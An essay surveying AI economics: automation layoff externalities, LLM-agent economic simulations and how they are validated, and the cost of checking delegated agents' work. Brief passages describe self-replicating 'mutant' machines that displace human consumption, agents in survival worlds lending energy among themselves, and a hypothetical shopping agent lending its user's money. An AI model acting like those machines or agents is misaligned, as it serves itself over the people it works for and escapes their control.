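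Hulten's theorem also assumes that prices reflect all the effects of a firm's decisions. That assumption fails if a firm's layoffs reduce what people spend at other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this externality. In the model, several identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Workers spend part of their wages on that product, while the firms' owners spend nothing on it.

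This example uses the paper's illustrative values, with the wage set at $100. Each of seven firms can use AI to do a task for $30 instead of paying a person $100, which saves $70 before installation costs. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so installing AI costs almost nothing for the first task but $50 for the next one once a firm has automated 50% of its tasks. A worker who loses her job recovers 30% of her lost wage through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $70. Workers spend half of their income on the firms' product, so her spending on it falls by $35.

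The firms share the market equally, so the firm that dismissed the worker loses only $5 of the $35. It automates more tasks as long as its saving of $70 exceeds this $5 plus the cost of installation, so it stops at 65% of them. If the firms decided together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35%.

| | Each firm decides alone | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 65% | 35% |
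| Change in profit per task, compared with no automation | +$1.63 | +$6.13 |
| Workers' income per original job | $54.50 | $75.50 |

Both owners and workers do worse when each firm decides alone. Let s be the saving per task, ℓ the spending lost per task, N the number of firms and k the rate at which installation gets harder. A firm deciding alone bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending per task, so it automates the share (s − ℓ/N)/k, while the best share for all firms together is (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and so would not automate too much.

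If installation costs nothing, the outcome can be worse than having no AI. Suppose AI costs $80 per task instead of $30. Each firm still gains by automating everything, because it saves $20 per task and loses only $5 of its own sales. But when all seven firms automate, each loses $35 of sales per task to save $20. A firm that didn't automate would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, so knowing about the problem doesn't help it, much as knowing about Braess's paradox doesn't help a driver.

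In this model, a firm automates the same amount whatever its rivals do, so the trap does not reinforce itself. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) instead describes a self-reinforcing loop in which lost wages reduce demand, lower demand cuts other firms' profits, and those firms adopt AI faster to save money. The paper adds that the white-collar workers most exposed to AI often belong to the top fifth of earners, who account for an estimated 47% to 65% of US consumer spending. Layoffs among these workers would therefore reduce spending out of proportion to the number of jobs lost.

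### What could offset the loss

Falling prices are the most familiar remedy. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to an earlier scenario of a "displacement spiral", argues that such a spiral would slow naturally, because when firms can produce more than people want to buy, prices fall and people buy more.

Prices fall in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but each firm always makes the same quantity, so lower prices cannot raise the amount sold. When dismissed workers buy less of the product, other people get more of it at a lower price. The paper measures welfare by wages and profits in money, which misses this benefit, so part of the loss in the table above is a transfer to other buyers. More productive AI makes firms in the model automate even further beyond the best joint level, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what people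 can actually consume in this case, because prices fall. Still, lower prices are little help to someone with no income, and they don't reduce what a household owes on its mortgage.

Another reply is that money a firm saves doesn't disappear. GDP is what households, firms, governments and foreigners (net of imports) spend on a country's output. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* points out that GDP therefore cannot rise while every part of that spending falls. Investors would also stop paying for AI if nobody had the income to buy what it produces. In the layoff model, the money that firms pay for AI and its installation leaves the sector and never returns, whereas in a whole economy it becomes income for chip makers, electricians and others, who spend some of it.

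If the owners in the example spent half of their profits on the product, firms deciding alone would automate about 61% of tasks instead of 65%, still far above 35%, according to a formula in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Lower wages also help only in part. They make replacing people less worthwhile, but each firm still bears only its share of the lost spending.

The loss would vanish if dismissed workers soon found work that paid as well. If the new work paid better, each layoff would eventually raise spending, other firms would get most of the benefit, and firms would automate too little. Past technologies often created new occupations. Fortune (2026) reports that David George of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs technology companies and so has an interest in the answer, used the historical record to dismiss an "AI job apocalypse" as a "complete fantasy". But new work can come too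 late for many of those who lost their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Jacobson and colleagues, who found that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, and Autor and colleagues, who found that the creation of new work had not always kept pace with displacement over the past four decades.

Public policy could also replace the lost spending. In the model, retraining and wage insurance reduce the loss by raising dismissed workers' income. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, supports spending but doesn't change how much firms automate, because a firm gets the same benefit from it whether it automates or not. A tax of $30 per automated task would make each of the seven firms bear the full $35 loss and stop automating at 35%. The model has no central bank, but if a central bank or government reliably added $35 of spending whenever automation removed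 $35, firms would impose no loss on one another and the tax would be unnecessary. However, it might not be able to act quickly enough or direct the spending to the firms that had lost it.

The layoff trap therefore depends less on whether the externality exists than on how quickly lost income returns. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not an active crisis. They suggest watching for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits.

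### What layoffs have shown so far

Company announcements are the clearest signs of displacement. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of them unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite a count of more than 100,000 technology workers laid off in 2025, with AI as a stated reason in more than half of the cases.

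Layoff announcements that cite AI are weak evidence about the whole economy. They cover the jobs that firms cut but not the jobs that other firms create. A chief executive may also prefer to blame AI rather than admit that the company hired too many people or is selling less.

Studies of employment records avoid some of these problems. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, early evidence from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in 2025 suggested that AI was affecting entry-level workers disproportionately. A firm can cut such jobs without an announcement by not replacing people who leave. This would harm people it would otherwise have hired, who would not appear in any count of layoffs.

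But employment can fall in one group of workers relative to another without falling overall. Suppose 100 young people work in occupations exposed to AI and 100 in other occupations. If ten of them move from the first group to the second, the exposed occupations have 90 workers and the others have 110. Employment in the exposed group is then 18% lower than in the other, although nobody is out of work. If the ten had lost their jobs and not found others, the gap would be only 10%. The layoff trap depends on how much income people lose in total, so testing it requires following workers to their next job and recording what it pays.

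### When machines mostly make machines

The layoff model assumes that firms still produce for people, even if fewer people can pay. Some theorists have asked what happens if people and AI agents trade less with each other, or if production stops serving people.

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, consider agents that each divide their money in fixed proportions between their own products and those of others. With two agents, a dollar that A spends on its own products stays with A, while a dollar it spends on B's products returns only if B buys from A. Let a be the benefit A gets per dollar from its own products and b the benefit per dollar from B's. If A spends the share p of its money on B's products and B spends the share q on A's, A's average benefit in the long run is

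V = q[pb + (1 − p)a]/(p + q).

Raising p increases V only if b is at least a(1 + 1/q). Since q cannot exceed 1, B's products must be at least twice as good as A's own. If they are only 50% better, A loses by buying only from B, even if B spends everything on A's products. A gets 1.5 times the benefit per dollar but has half the money, so its total benefit is 0.75 instead of 1. In some equilibria with more agents, much more powerful agents sell nothing to weaker ones and so don't benefit them.

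The model makes strong assumptions: the amount of money is fixed, agents never change how they divide their spending, and they care only about the very long run. Households can usually buy cheaper electricity without worrying about whether the power company will buy anything from them. The model is most relevant to a group of people, or a country, that sells little of what owners of powerful AI want. Such a group may have trouble paying for AI, however useful AI would be to them.

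Ely and Szentes describe a more extreme outcome in a 2023 model, which Hadfield and Koh summarise. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some are "mutants" that each tend to make more than one copy of themselves, and buyers cannot always tell them from machines that work properly.

Suppose each ordinary machine makes one replacement and spends the rest of its time making goods for people, while each mutant makes an average of 1.1 copies of itself and fewer goods. If mutants start as 1% of the machines, the ratio of mutants to ordinary machines grows by 10% each generation. Mutants make up half of the machines after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. Prices don't stop them, because buyers who can't tell the two types apart pay the same for both. Inspections would remove the mutants that fail them, but any that pass would keep multiplying.

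In the model by Ely and Szentes, mutants take over in every stable equilibrium. All economic activity becomes machines producing machines, and human consumption falls to zero. A competitive equilibrium is then no longer guaranteed to be efficient, since people would be better off if some of the machines made goods for them. The argument that investment in AI needs consumers with income also fails here. It holds when investors are people who ultimately want to consume, but machines that reproduce without regard to anyone's wishes can keep investing without customers. GDP might still show a boom, because it counts a new machine as output even if the machine never makes anything for a person.

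## Can a simulated economy predict the real one?

Ely and Szentes could work out on paper what would happen in their economy because it contains only two types of machine. A real economy has millions of households and firms that all differ, so researchers often simulate it on a computer instead. Some researchers use AI agents in these simulations to stand in for people, for example to forecast how workers would respond to a tax. Others study the agents themselves, as Bansal and colleagues did in their simulated restaurant market, to learn what would happen if software made the decisions.

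Whether a result counts as an error depends on the simulation's purpose. If agents that stand in for people save nearly all of a cash gift, the simulation is wrong, because people spend more of such gifts. The same behaviour would be a finding in a simulation meant to show what AI agents would do with the money.

### How agent-based models work

An agent-based model simulates individual decision-makers and their interactions to compute the aggregate outcome. The modeller gives each simulated household or firm a rule for acting on what it observes, and the computer repeatedly applies these rules and updates the economy. The modeller doesn't have to assume that markets reach an equilibrium, so prices in the model can cycle or crash.

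In Thomas Schelling's classic 1971 model of segregation, households from two groups move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The town can end up sharply divided even if every household would be content in a mixed street. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) explain in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that such a result shows a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but other mechanisms could produce it too. Schelling's model leaves out structural racism and discriminatory lending, for example, which many social scientists consider the main causes of segregation.

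Modellers can also adjust a model in many ways. A model with ten unknown numbers, each with five plausible values, has almost 10 million possible versions. Some versions will probably match past data even if the model's rules are wrong, and testing them all is rarely practical. Larooij and Törnberg add that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that some published findings were caused by software bugs.

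### Rules learned from data and from text

A hand-written rule might have every household spend 90% of its income. Modellers often chose such rules because they seemed sensible, without much evidence that people follow them. Machine learning offers two alternatives. In behavioural cloning, a program learns to copy decisions recorded in data, such as household surveys. In reinforcement learning, it finds by trial and error which decisions earn the highest reward. The second method shows how a household seeking that reward would behave, which may not be how real households behave.

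A researcher can describe a household and its situation to a language model in words, perhaps including news that the local factory will close, and ask what the household would do. Nobody has to write a rule for factory closures in advance.

A language model may describe people inaccurately. Larooij and Törnberg cite studies in which models asked to imitate members of a social group produced exaggerated stereotypes. Models are also trained on a lot of social science, so when a simulation reproduces a well-known finding, the model may only be repeating its training data.

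*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports concerns that language-model agents behave too much alike. This can make a simulation's total demand wrong even if its agents match people on average. If every simulated shopper has the same price limit, demand drops to zero once the price exceeds it, instead of falling gradually as it does when shoppers have different limits.

Simulated agents may also learn less than real firms and workers, who develop new skills and strategies over several years. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents can remember past events and revise their plans, but the model behind them stays fixed, so they don't acquire lasting new skills or strategies during a simulation.

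### The Lucas critique

A rule that describes behaviour accurately under one policy may fail under another. Suppose a shop sells 40 pairs of headphones a day at $70. On a few random days it cuts the price to $56 without warning and sells 60 pairs. Its forecasting software estimates from these sales that a discount adds 20 sales a day, and predicts that a discount every Friday will raise weekly revenue from $19,600 to $20,160.

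But once customers know about the Friday discount, they can wait for it. If ten of the usual 40 customers on each of the other six days wait, the shop sells 30 pairs on each of those days and 120 on Friday. Its weekly revenue falls to $19,320. Customers now expect the discount, although their tastes haven't changed and the old data were accurate.

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that when a government policy changes, people's expectations and best decisions change too, so equations fitted to their earlier behaviour may no longer hold. Models of individual decisions later became standard. They rely on things that economists hoped a policy would not change, such as preferences and technology.

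A rule copied from data on how households behave when taxes are stable gives little basis for predicting their response to a large tax change. Reinforcement learning can retrain the simulated households under the new tax, but they will still pursue whatever goal the modeller gave them. A language model has an advantage because it can read that a shop will offer a discount on Friday and decide to wait. But the shop needs to know how many customers will wait, and a plausible decision by each simulated customer doesn't guarantee the right number.

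*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests tax policies on language-model agents with different personas, such as an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution. The agents periodically vote on who should set the taxes, and the paper argues that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can change with the economy. This seems too optimistic, because holding votes doesn't test whether the agents respond to new rules as people would, and realistic responses matter even more when the rules keep changing.

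### What validation requires

Validation means checking whether a model represents the real world accurately enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, found in a March 2025 search, in which language models played people interacting with each other. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking raters whether the behaviour seemed believable. Some studies used another language model as the rater. Such ratings are weak evidence because statistical comparisons often find clear differences between human and generated text that people miss.

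Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard. The check should concern whatever the model is meant to explain, so a simulation of how rumours spread needs data on what people share, not on how they write. It should use data from people or experiments registered in advance. The result should also hold over repeated runs and, where feasible, under different settings. For a simulated economy, this calls for at least four kinds of check:

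- Individual behaviour: a simulated household should change its spending much as a similar real household does.
- Distributions: the simulation should contain about the right number of people who spend little, earn a lot or have no job.
- Response to shocks: after a recession or a tax change, wages, prices and output should move in the right direction, by about the right amount and at about the right time.
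- Data not used in fitting: all of this should hold for years or places that the modeller did not use to choose the rules.

A simulation can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it can match a population as a whole but get the individuals wrong. Testing a language model on unseen data is also hard, because a model used to forecast the economy of 2020 may have been trained on text about the pandemic.

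### The Economic World Model

Mi and colleagues ran versions of all four checks on their Economic World Model, a simulation of the US economy. Its household rules are neural networks trained on repeated interviews with the same households in a government survey. The spending rule was trained on 32,401 pairs of interviews from 2014 to 2018. Given a household's spending at the earlier interview, it predicts how much that spending will change by the later one. Conventional equations describe how firms produce, how wages adjust to the supply of labour and how the government's budget adds up.

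These equations contain numbers that nobody can observe directly, such as how patient households are. Mi and colleagues tried 512 combinations and kept the one whose simulated economy best matched national data for 2015 to 2019. This calibration reduced the error by 45% in the simulated runs used for the search, by 33% in new runs of the same years, and by 17% in the test years, 2020 to 2025. Measuring the improvement only in the search runs would therefore have made calibration look more than twice as effective as it was in the test years.

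Mi and colleagues compared the real and simulated distributions by dividing households into ranges of spending and measuring how much the shares in each range overlapped. Suppose 30% of real households spend little, 50% spend a medium amount and 20% spend a lot, while the simulated shares are 40%, 45% and 15%. Adding the smaller share in each range gives an overlap of 30 + 45 + 15 = 90%. In the test years, the overlap was 94.9% for spending and 78.0% for hours worked. The overlap for hours was lower partly because the simulation had too few people without work. In the data, 24.1% worked no hours, but the simulation would have put only about 7% at zero.

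The high overlap in spending is limited evidence that the simulation can predict the real economy, because the prediction starts from what each household actually spent a few months earlier. A forecast of no change might also give a distribution close to the real one. Mi and colleagues do not report the overlap for that forecast.

Changes in spending are a harder test. Mi and colleagues divide the typical error by the standard deviation of the real changes, so predicting the average change for every household would score 1 and a perfect forecast would score 0. The rules scored 0.883 for spending and 0.941 for hours. Subtracting the squared scores from 1 gives the share of variation the rules explain, which is about 22% for changes in spending and 11% for changes in hours. The rules are therefore only slightly better than a forecast of no change.

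### Would a naive forecast do as well?

Mi and colleagues report that their one-year forecasts of economy-wide output, consumption and productive capital in 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual values. Each forecast started from the actual state of the economy the year before. Output seldom changes by more than a few per cent in a year, so an error below 1% is not hard to achieve in a calm period. According to the US national accounts, output grew at nearly the same rate in 2023 and 2024, so repeating the 2023 growth rate would also have predicted 2024 output to well within 0.8%.

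The paper compares its forecasts only with those of a 1999 model that Mark Gertler designed to study government debt and social security. In a longer test starting in 2014, the Economic World Model's typical error in the level of consumption between 2020 and 2024 was about 7%. The error for Gertler's model was about 30%, which makes it an easy benchmark to beat.

US output grew by about 2.5% a year from 2015 to 2019. A naive forecast that this rate would continue would have been about 4.5 percentage points too high in 2020, about 3.5 too low in 2021, and within half a point in each of the next three years. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 2.6 points, compared with 2.71 for the Economic World Model and 2.66 for Gertler's model over the same years. Because the naive forecast of output growth does about as well as either model, the forecasts provide little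 evidence that the simulation has captured how the economy works. The simulation could still be useful, since a constant growth rate cannot show what a tax or a shock would do.

Neither model predicted the fall in output in 2020. An economic model can't fairly be expected to predict a pandemic, so Mi and colleagues also simulated one. They cut the hours people worked in 2020 by a fixed percentage, restored them in 2021 and compared the results with what happened. With a cut of 8%, output and consumption fell and debt rose relative to GDP, as they did in reality. Output then grew by 5.2% in 2021, close to the real 6.1%, but consumption grew by only 3.1%, compared with the real 8.5%. The agreement on direction is encouraging, but the researchers chose the size and length of the cut, so some recovery in hours and output was to be expected once they lifted it.

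### Testing policies inside the simulation

The Lucas critique matters most when a simulation is used to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Mi and colleagues used their Economic World Model to simulate a government that borrows heavily, with its debt rising to 180% of GDP by 2018 and falling back to 121% by 2024. In both this model and Gertler's, households consumed more at first and total investment fell. But output rose by 0.1% in the Economic World Model and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's, so a government would draw opposite conclusions about growth from the two models.

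No real data exist for this policy, so, as Mi and colleagues say, the comparison cannot establish which model is right. But the household rules give reason for doubt, because they stayed fixed throughout the experiment and come from years in which US households had no reason to expect such a policy. Real households might save more if they expected higher taxes to pay off the debt.

Mi and colleagues also let a language model set taxes to raise GDP. When it could test policies in the Economic World Model before choosing, simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.9% higher than when it chose directly, or 10.3% higher in a version with an epidemic. But these gains were also measured in the Economic World Model, so the language model was choosing the policies that scored best in the same simulation used to evaluate them.

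Searching a simulation for the best policy tends to favor policies whose benefits it overestimates. Suppose ten tax plans would all leave real GDP unchanged, and the simulation's estimates have independent errors of typically 2%. The plan with the best estimate will, on average, appear to raise GDP by about 3%. In the Economic World Model, the chosen plans cut income taxes, and total hours worked rose by more than 13%. The simulated gain therefore depends on the model's rule for hours worked, which explained only 11% of the variation in how real households changed their hours.

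Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, also train a language model on simulated consequences. They use six simulators based on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, a standard type in macroeconomics in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks hit the economy. They do this because policy advice can sound sensible without fitting how an economy develops, especially when effects take several quarters to appear. Simulating the consequences of advice is a better test than judging how sensible it sounds, but the advice can only be as good as the simulator. A stronger test would score the chosen policies in a model with different assumptions, or compare the predicted effects with those of real tax changes.

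### A town run by language models

The Economic World Model uses language models only to set policy. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) has them make the residents' decisions as well. It places 100 agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with its real buildings and 762 businesses. The agents work shifts, buy food and talk to one another, and some own businesses, where they can set prices and pay wages. In every simulated hour of all 91 runs, the agents' balances added up exactly to the money in the system.

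Regmi and colleagues varied how many tourists arrived. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks, and the comparison between the quietest and busiest settings gave these averages, with money in Nepalese rupees:

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
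| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

With twelve times as many tourists, more businesses made sales and each earned more, but hardly any of the extra money reached the workers. Wages fell from 90% to 20% as a share of revenue. Residents' spending, calculated as revenue minus tourists' spending, was about 202,000 rupees in the quiet runs and 203,000 in the busy ones.

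In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of a typical agent's wealth. Thirteen days later, they still had 96.7% of the money. They had spent an average of only 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4% of the grant, and the difference could have been due to chance. Regmi and colleagues cite a typical range of 20% to 50% for people.

Because of this difference, a government that tested a cash grant on these agents would conclude that the grant does almost nothing for local businesses. Suppose each purchase becomes another resident's income, and each resident spends the same share, m, of what they receive. A grant of 5,000 rupees then leads to total purchases of 5,000 × m/(1 − m). That is between 1,250 and 5,000 rupees for the human range of 20% to 50%, but only about 208 rupees when m is 4%.

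The agents' thrift may partly come from the simulation's design. The only purchasing tool that Regmi and colleagues name is for buying food, and people with extra money don't eat much more in two weeks, though they might repair a roof or buy a phone. Thirteen days is also a short time to spend a windfall.

The fixed prices and wages also have more than one possible explanation. Owners used the price-changing tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions by all agents. They may have judged their prices to be right, or never considered changing them. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out. This would help to distinguish between the two explanations, but they did not test it.

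### How long to watch, and which model to use

The conclusions also depended on how long the simulation ran. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking had hardly changed, and its correlation with the starting ranking was 0.964 (1 would mean that everyone had kept their place). The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26 weeks. Over the same periods, the share of agents who had moved to a different fifth of the ranking rose from 21% to 45% and then 46%, compared with the 80% expected from a random reshuffle.

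A researcher who stopped after two weeks, as most do, would therefore have described the distribution of wealth as fixed. Some of the difference is expected, since rankings in any economy change more in half a year than in two weeks. The longer results also come from only four 12-week runs and one 26-week run. Still, all four 12-week runs showed more movement than any two-week run.

Regmi and colleagues then switched the agents from one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to another, gpt-oss-20b. They compared nine pairs of runs, with both runs in each pair starting from the same conditions. Each of the eight outcomes they report changed in the same direction in all nine pairs, which would happen by chance less than 0.4% of the time for any one outcome. Typical wealth fell by 23%, and 62% more agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect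 on the economy, but that test used only six pairs of runs and could have missed a moderate effect.

Part of this change may reflect competence more than economic behaviour, because failures of the economic tools more than doubled with gpt-oss-20b. The eight outcomes also exclude wages and prices, so the comparison doesn't show whether another model would have passed the tourists' money on.

This sensitivity to the choice of model is a problem for both uses of the simulation. When the agents stand in for people, two models that give different answers about the same residents of Pokhara can't both be right. When researchers are studying the agents themselves, the findings apply to Qwen3.8-27B in this town and may not carry over to the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that most commercial agents use.

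Agents can also fail to adapt to the simulation's limits. The software capped the number of conversations an agent could join, and between 94% and 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly for this reason. In one run the agents received the same error message 3,894 times, and Regmi and colleagues found no sign that they used the tool less. The exact bookkeeping could not reveal this kind of problem because it shows only that the program moved money correctly, not whether the residents behave like people in Pokhara.

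### Agents that trade for themselves

Researchers can avoid the question of whether AI agents resemble people by studying the agents as themselves. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked whether economic relations appear among agents that aren't told to trade. They built 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents that ran on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day plus a small amount each time it used its model, and dropped out when it had none left. It could earn more only by solving one of three cybersecurity tasks offered each day, so an agent without work lasted less than two weeks.

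Agents could also send one another energy, and they did so 86 times in the main set of 12 worlds. Thirty-four of these transfers went to agents with too little energy for the next day's charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough. Agents also made loans and traded votes for access to tasks. In a separate world without tasks, they sent 76 public messages but transferred nothing. This suggests that trade depended on scarce, paid work, but it is weak evidence from a single world, and agents also made no transfers in two of the 12 worlds with tasks.

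Zhang and Shang then tested whether the power to assign work mattered. In half of the 12 worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the tasks. In the other half, they held the same elections, but the software assigned the tasks at random. Inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher when the leader assigned the tasks, on a scale where 0 means complete equality. Yet fewer days passed without anyone being given a task, and the longest periods of exclusion were shorter.

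Whether agents helped one another depended less on their instructions than on what happened when they ran out of energy. Removing the instruction to survive hardly changed how often they supported one another. But when running out of energy no longer had an effect, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds, while the agents kept competing for control of the tasks. Zhang and Shang conclude that anyone overseeing a group of agents should examine what the system allows the agents to do, as well as what the agents write.

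Unlike commercial agents, these agents have no principals. The energy they earn is their own, and nobody can top up their balance, take it away or tell them to stop lending. A shopping agent that lent its user's money to a struggling agent would exceed its instructions, so the loans may not appear in a real market. The effect of controlling scarce work seems more likely to carry over, because a marketplace that decides which agents get orders has similar power. Testing either prediction would require a simulation with principals, and neither Zhang and Shang's worlds nor the simulated Pokhara includes any people.

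## When can a person safely leave decisions to an agent?

A commercial agent has a principal, who can give it instructions, check its work and take back control of a decision. All of this takes time, and people use agents mostly to save time. A principal who leaves everything to the agent saves the most time, but the agent's mistakes can cost her and other people money.

### Instructions have gaps

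Suppose Maya asks her agent to book the cheapest hotel within a mile of a conference, and it books a non-refundable bed in a shared dormitory. The agent has done what she asked. She could have ruled out dormitories, but she would also have had to think of windowless rooms and hotels with building work next door. Writing a full list would take her longer than booking the room herself.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, and spelling out even the foreseeable cases often costs more than it saves. Contracts work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. A building contract may not mention working hours, but builders know not to drill at 3 a.m. If the parties disagree about something the contract omits, a court can decide which terms are implied.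 A human assistant booking Maya's hotel would draw on the same shared background and would probably ask her before choosing a dormitory.

Like a human assistant, an AI agent has to fill the gaps in its instructions. Language models have learned a lot about law and custom from text, so they often guess well, but they can still give too little weight to a custom when it conflicts with an explicit word such as "cheapest". A human assistant who makes this mistake may lose the job, whereas software bears none of the loss. Better instructions leave smaller gaps but don't eliminate them, so a principal also has to decide which of the agent's decisions to check.

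### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent has made a mistake, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds the mistake in time, it is worth making when

p × L > c.

Suppose Maya's agent books a holiday cottage for her and her friends, with a 1% chance of choosing the wrong week. A mistake would cost Maya $200 and her friends $300 in total, and checking the booking would take time worth $3 to her. Her own expected loss is 0.01 × $200 = $2, so she skips the check. But the group's expected loss is 0.01 × $500 = $5, so the check would have been worthwhile. Her friends' loss is an externality, like the delay that drivers in Braess's network cause one another.

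With these losses, Maya checks for her own sake if the error rate is above 1.5%, while the group gains from a check at any rate above 0.6%. Their interests conflict only between those rates, where Maya skips a check that would benefit the group. A more accurate agent can therefore make the group worse off. At an error rate of 1.6%, Maya checks, and the total cost is the $3 of her time. If the rate falls to 1%, she stops checking, and the expected cost rises to $5.

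Real checks also miss mistakes. A check that finds half of them is worth half as much, or $2.50 to the group in this example, which is less than the check costs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people review the work of an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster, which lowers the cost of a check. It also made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

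Some questions are much easier to check than others. Software can easily compare a hotel bill with a price limit, but only Maya can judge whether she would like the room. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, such as receipts and database entries, and notes that goals like treating someone fairly generally can't be reduced to one test. It also lists six conditions for successful delegation: the agent must understand the request, the person must have the authority to make it, each action must be permitted, the outside system must carry it out as expected, someone must observe the result, and a failure must trigger a repair. If each condition holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold only about 94% of the time.

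### When the employer bears the loss

At work, the person who decides whether to check an agent's output is often not the one who loses most from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, leave it to AI, or leave it to AI and check the result. In the paper's example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%.

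Suppose a worker can't spot the AI's mistakes, and doing the task herself costs her 1.5 in effort. Her own work is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.5 = 3.0 to her. Leaving the task to AI takes no effort and is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so she delegates. This lowers the task's value to her employer, who bears 30% of the cost of her effort in this example, from about 7.1 to 4.9.

If the AI had succeeded only 60% of the time, delegation would have been worth 2.4 to her and she would have kept the task. So here too, a better AI leads to a worse result. The result improves if the worker is good at finding errors. Under the paper's formula for detection, a worker with a high score for this skill would delegate, catch about 60% of the AI's mistakes and redo those tasks. This raises the success rate to about 81% and the employer's value to about 8.7.

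Each worker picks the option that is best for her, and neither is careless or misinformed. Because she compares whole options, a tiny change can move her from doing every task herself to delegating every task. Huang and colleagues show that such jumps don't depend on the particular numbers. An employer may therefore see no gradual decline in care to warn of the jump. The researchers also find that the employer's gain doesn't always grow as the worker's incentives get stronger, so changing those incentives is not a sure remedy.

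### How too little checking becomes normal

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) asks what happens when many people make this choice at once. Each player is an AI user who either checks the AI's output where that matters or accepts it unchecked. A player's payoff is T for skipping the check while the other player checks, R when both check, P when neither does, and S for checking alone. Hila assumes that T > R > P > S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

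Hila ranks the payoffs without giving amounts, but the cottage example produces the same ranking if two people rely on each other's work and each one's mistake costs the other $300. Your expected cost is then:

| | The other person checks | The other person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You check | $3 | $6 |
| You don't check | $2 | $5 |

Skipping the check saves you $1 whatever the other person does. The same is true for them, so in the only equilibrium of a single round, neither of you checks and you each lose $5 instead of the $3 you would each lose if you both checked.

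Two people who keep working together can do better, in the same way that two sellers can keep prices high. If each would permanently stop checking after the other skipped a check, both will keep checking as long as they value the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But each has to find out whether the other has checked, which is hard among thousands of strangers. In a large group, one person's checking also has little effect on what she receives, so she has a reason to leave it to others.

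Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose a checked report takes a freelancer five hours and an unchecked one takes two. If clients can't tell them apart, they pay the same for both, and freelancers who skip the check can charge less than half as much and still earn the same hourly rate. Those who check lose work until they give up checking or leave. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in and describes it with a formula for the benefit that a person gets from delegating when n people delegate:

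U(n) = P(n)/C + rn.

Here P is the quality of the results (not the payoff P above), C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from working as others do, for instance because tools and deadlines are set up for that way of working. Suppose that as everyone adopts the habit, quality falls from 10 to 6 while C stays at 2, so the first term falls from 5 to 3. If the second term rises from 0 to 3, each person's benefit rises from 5 to 6 even though the work is much worse. Hila also expects people who stop checking to lose the skill, which would make it harder to go back.

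Lock-in is one of three outcomes that Hila considers plausible for a whole population. In another, a lasting minority keeps checking because its members care about accuracy or want to understand the answer. The third depends on institutions that require people to disclose their use of AI and record their sources, and that reward or punish them accordingly.

Sometimes an agreement is enough. Hila's second game covers small groups whose members want the same thing, such as a start-up deciding whether everyone should document what the AI wrote. Each member does best by doing what the others do, so everyone documenting and no one documenting are both equilibria. Suppose mutual documenting is worth 4 to each person, documenting alone is worth 1, and not documenting is always worth 2. A member who meets colleagues at random then gains from documenting only if more than a third of them do so. A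 single conversation could move the group past that point. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a promise to check does not by itself remove the $1 saving from breaking it.

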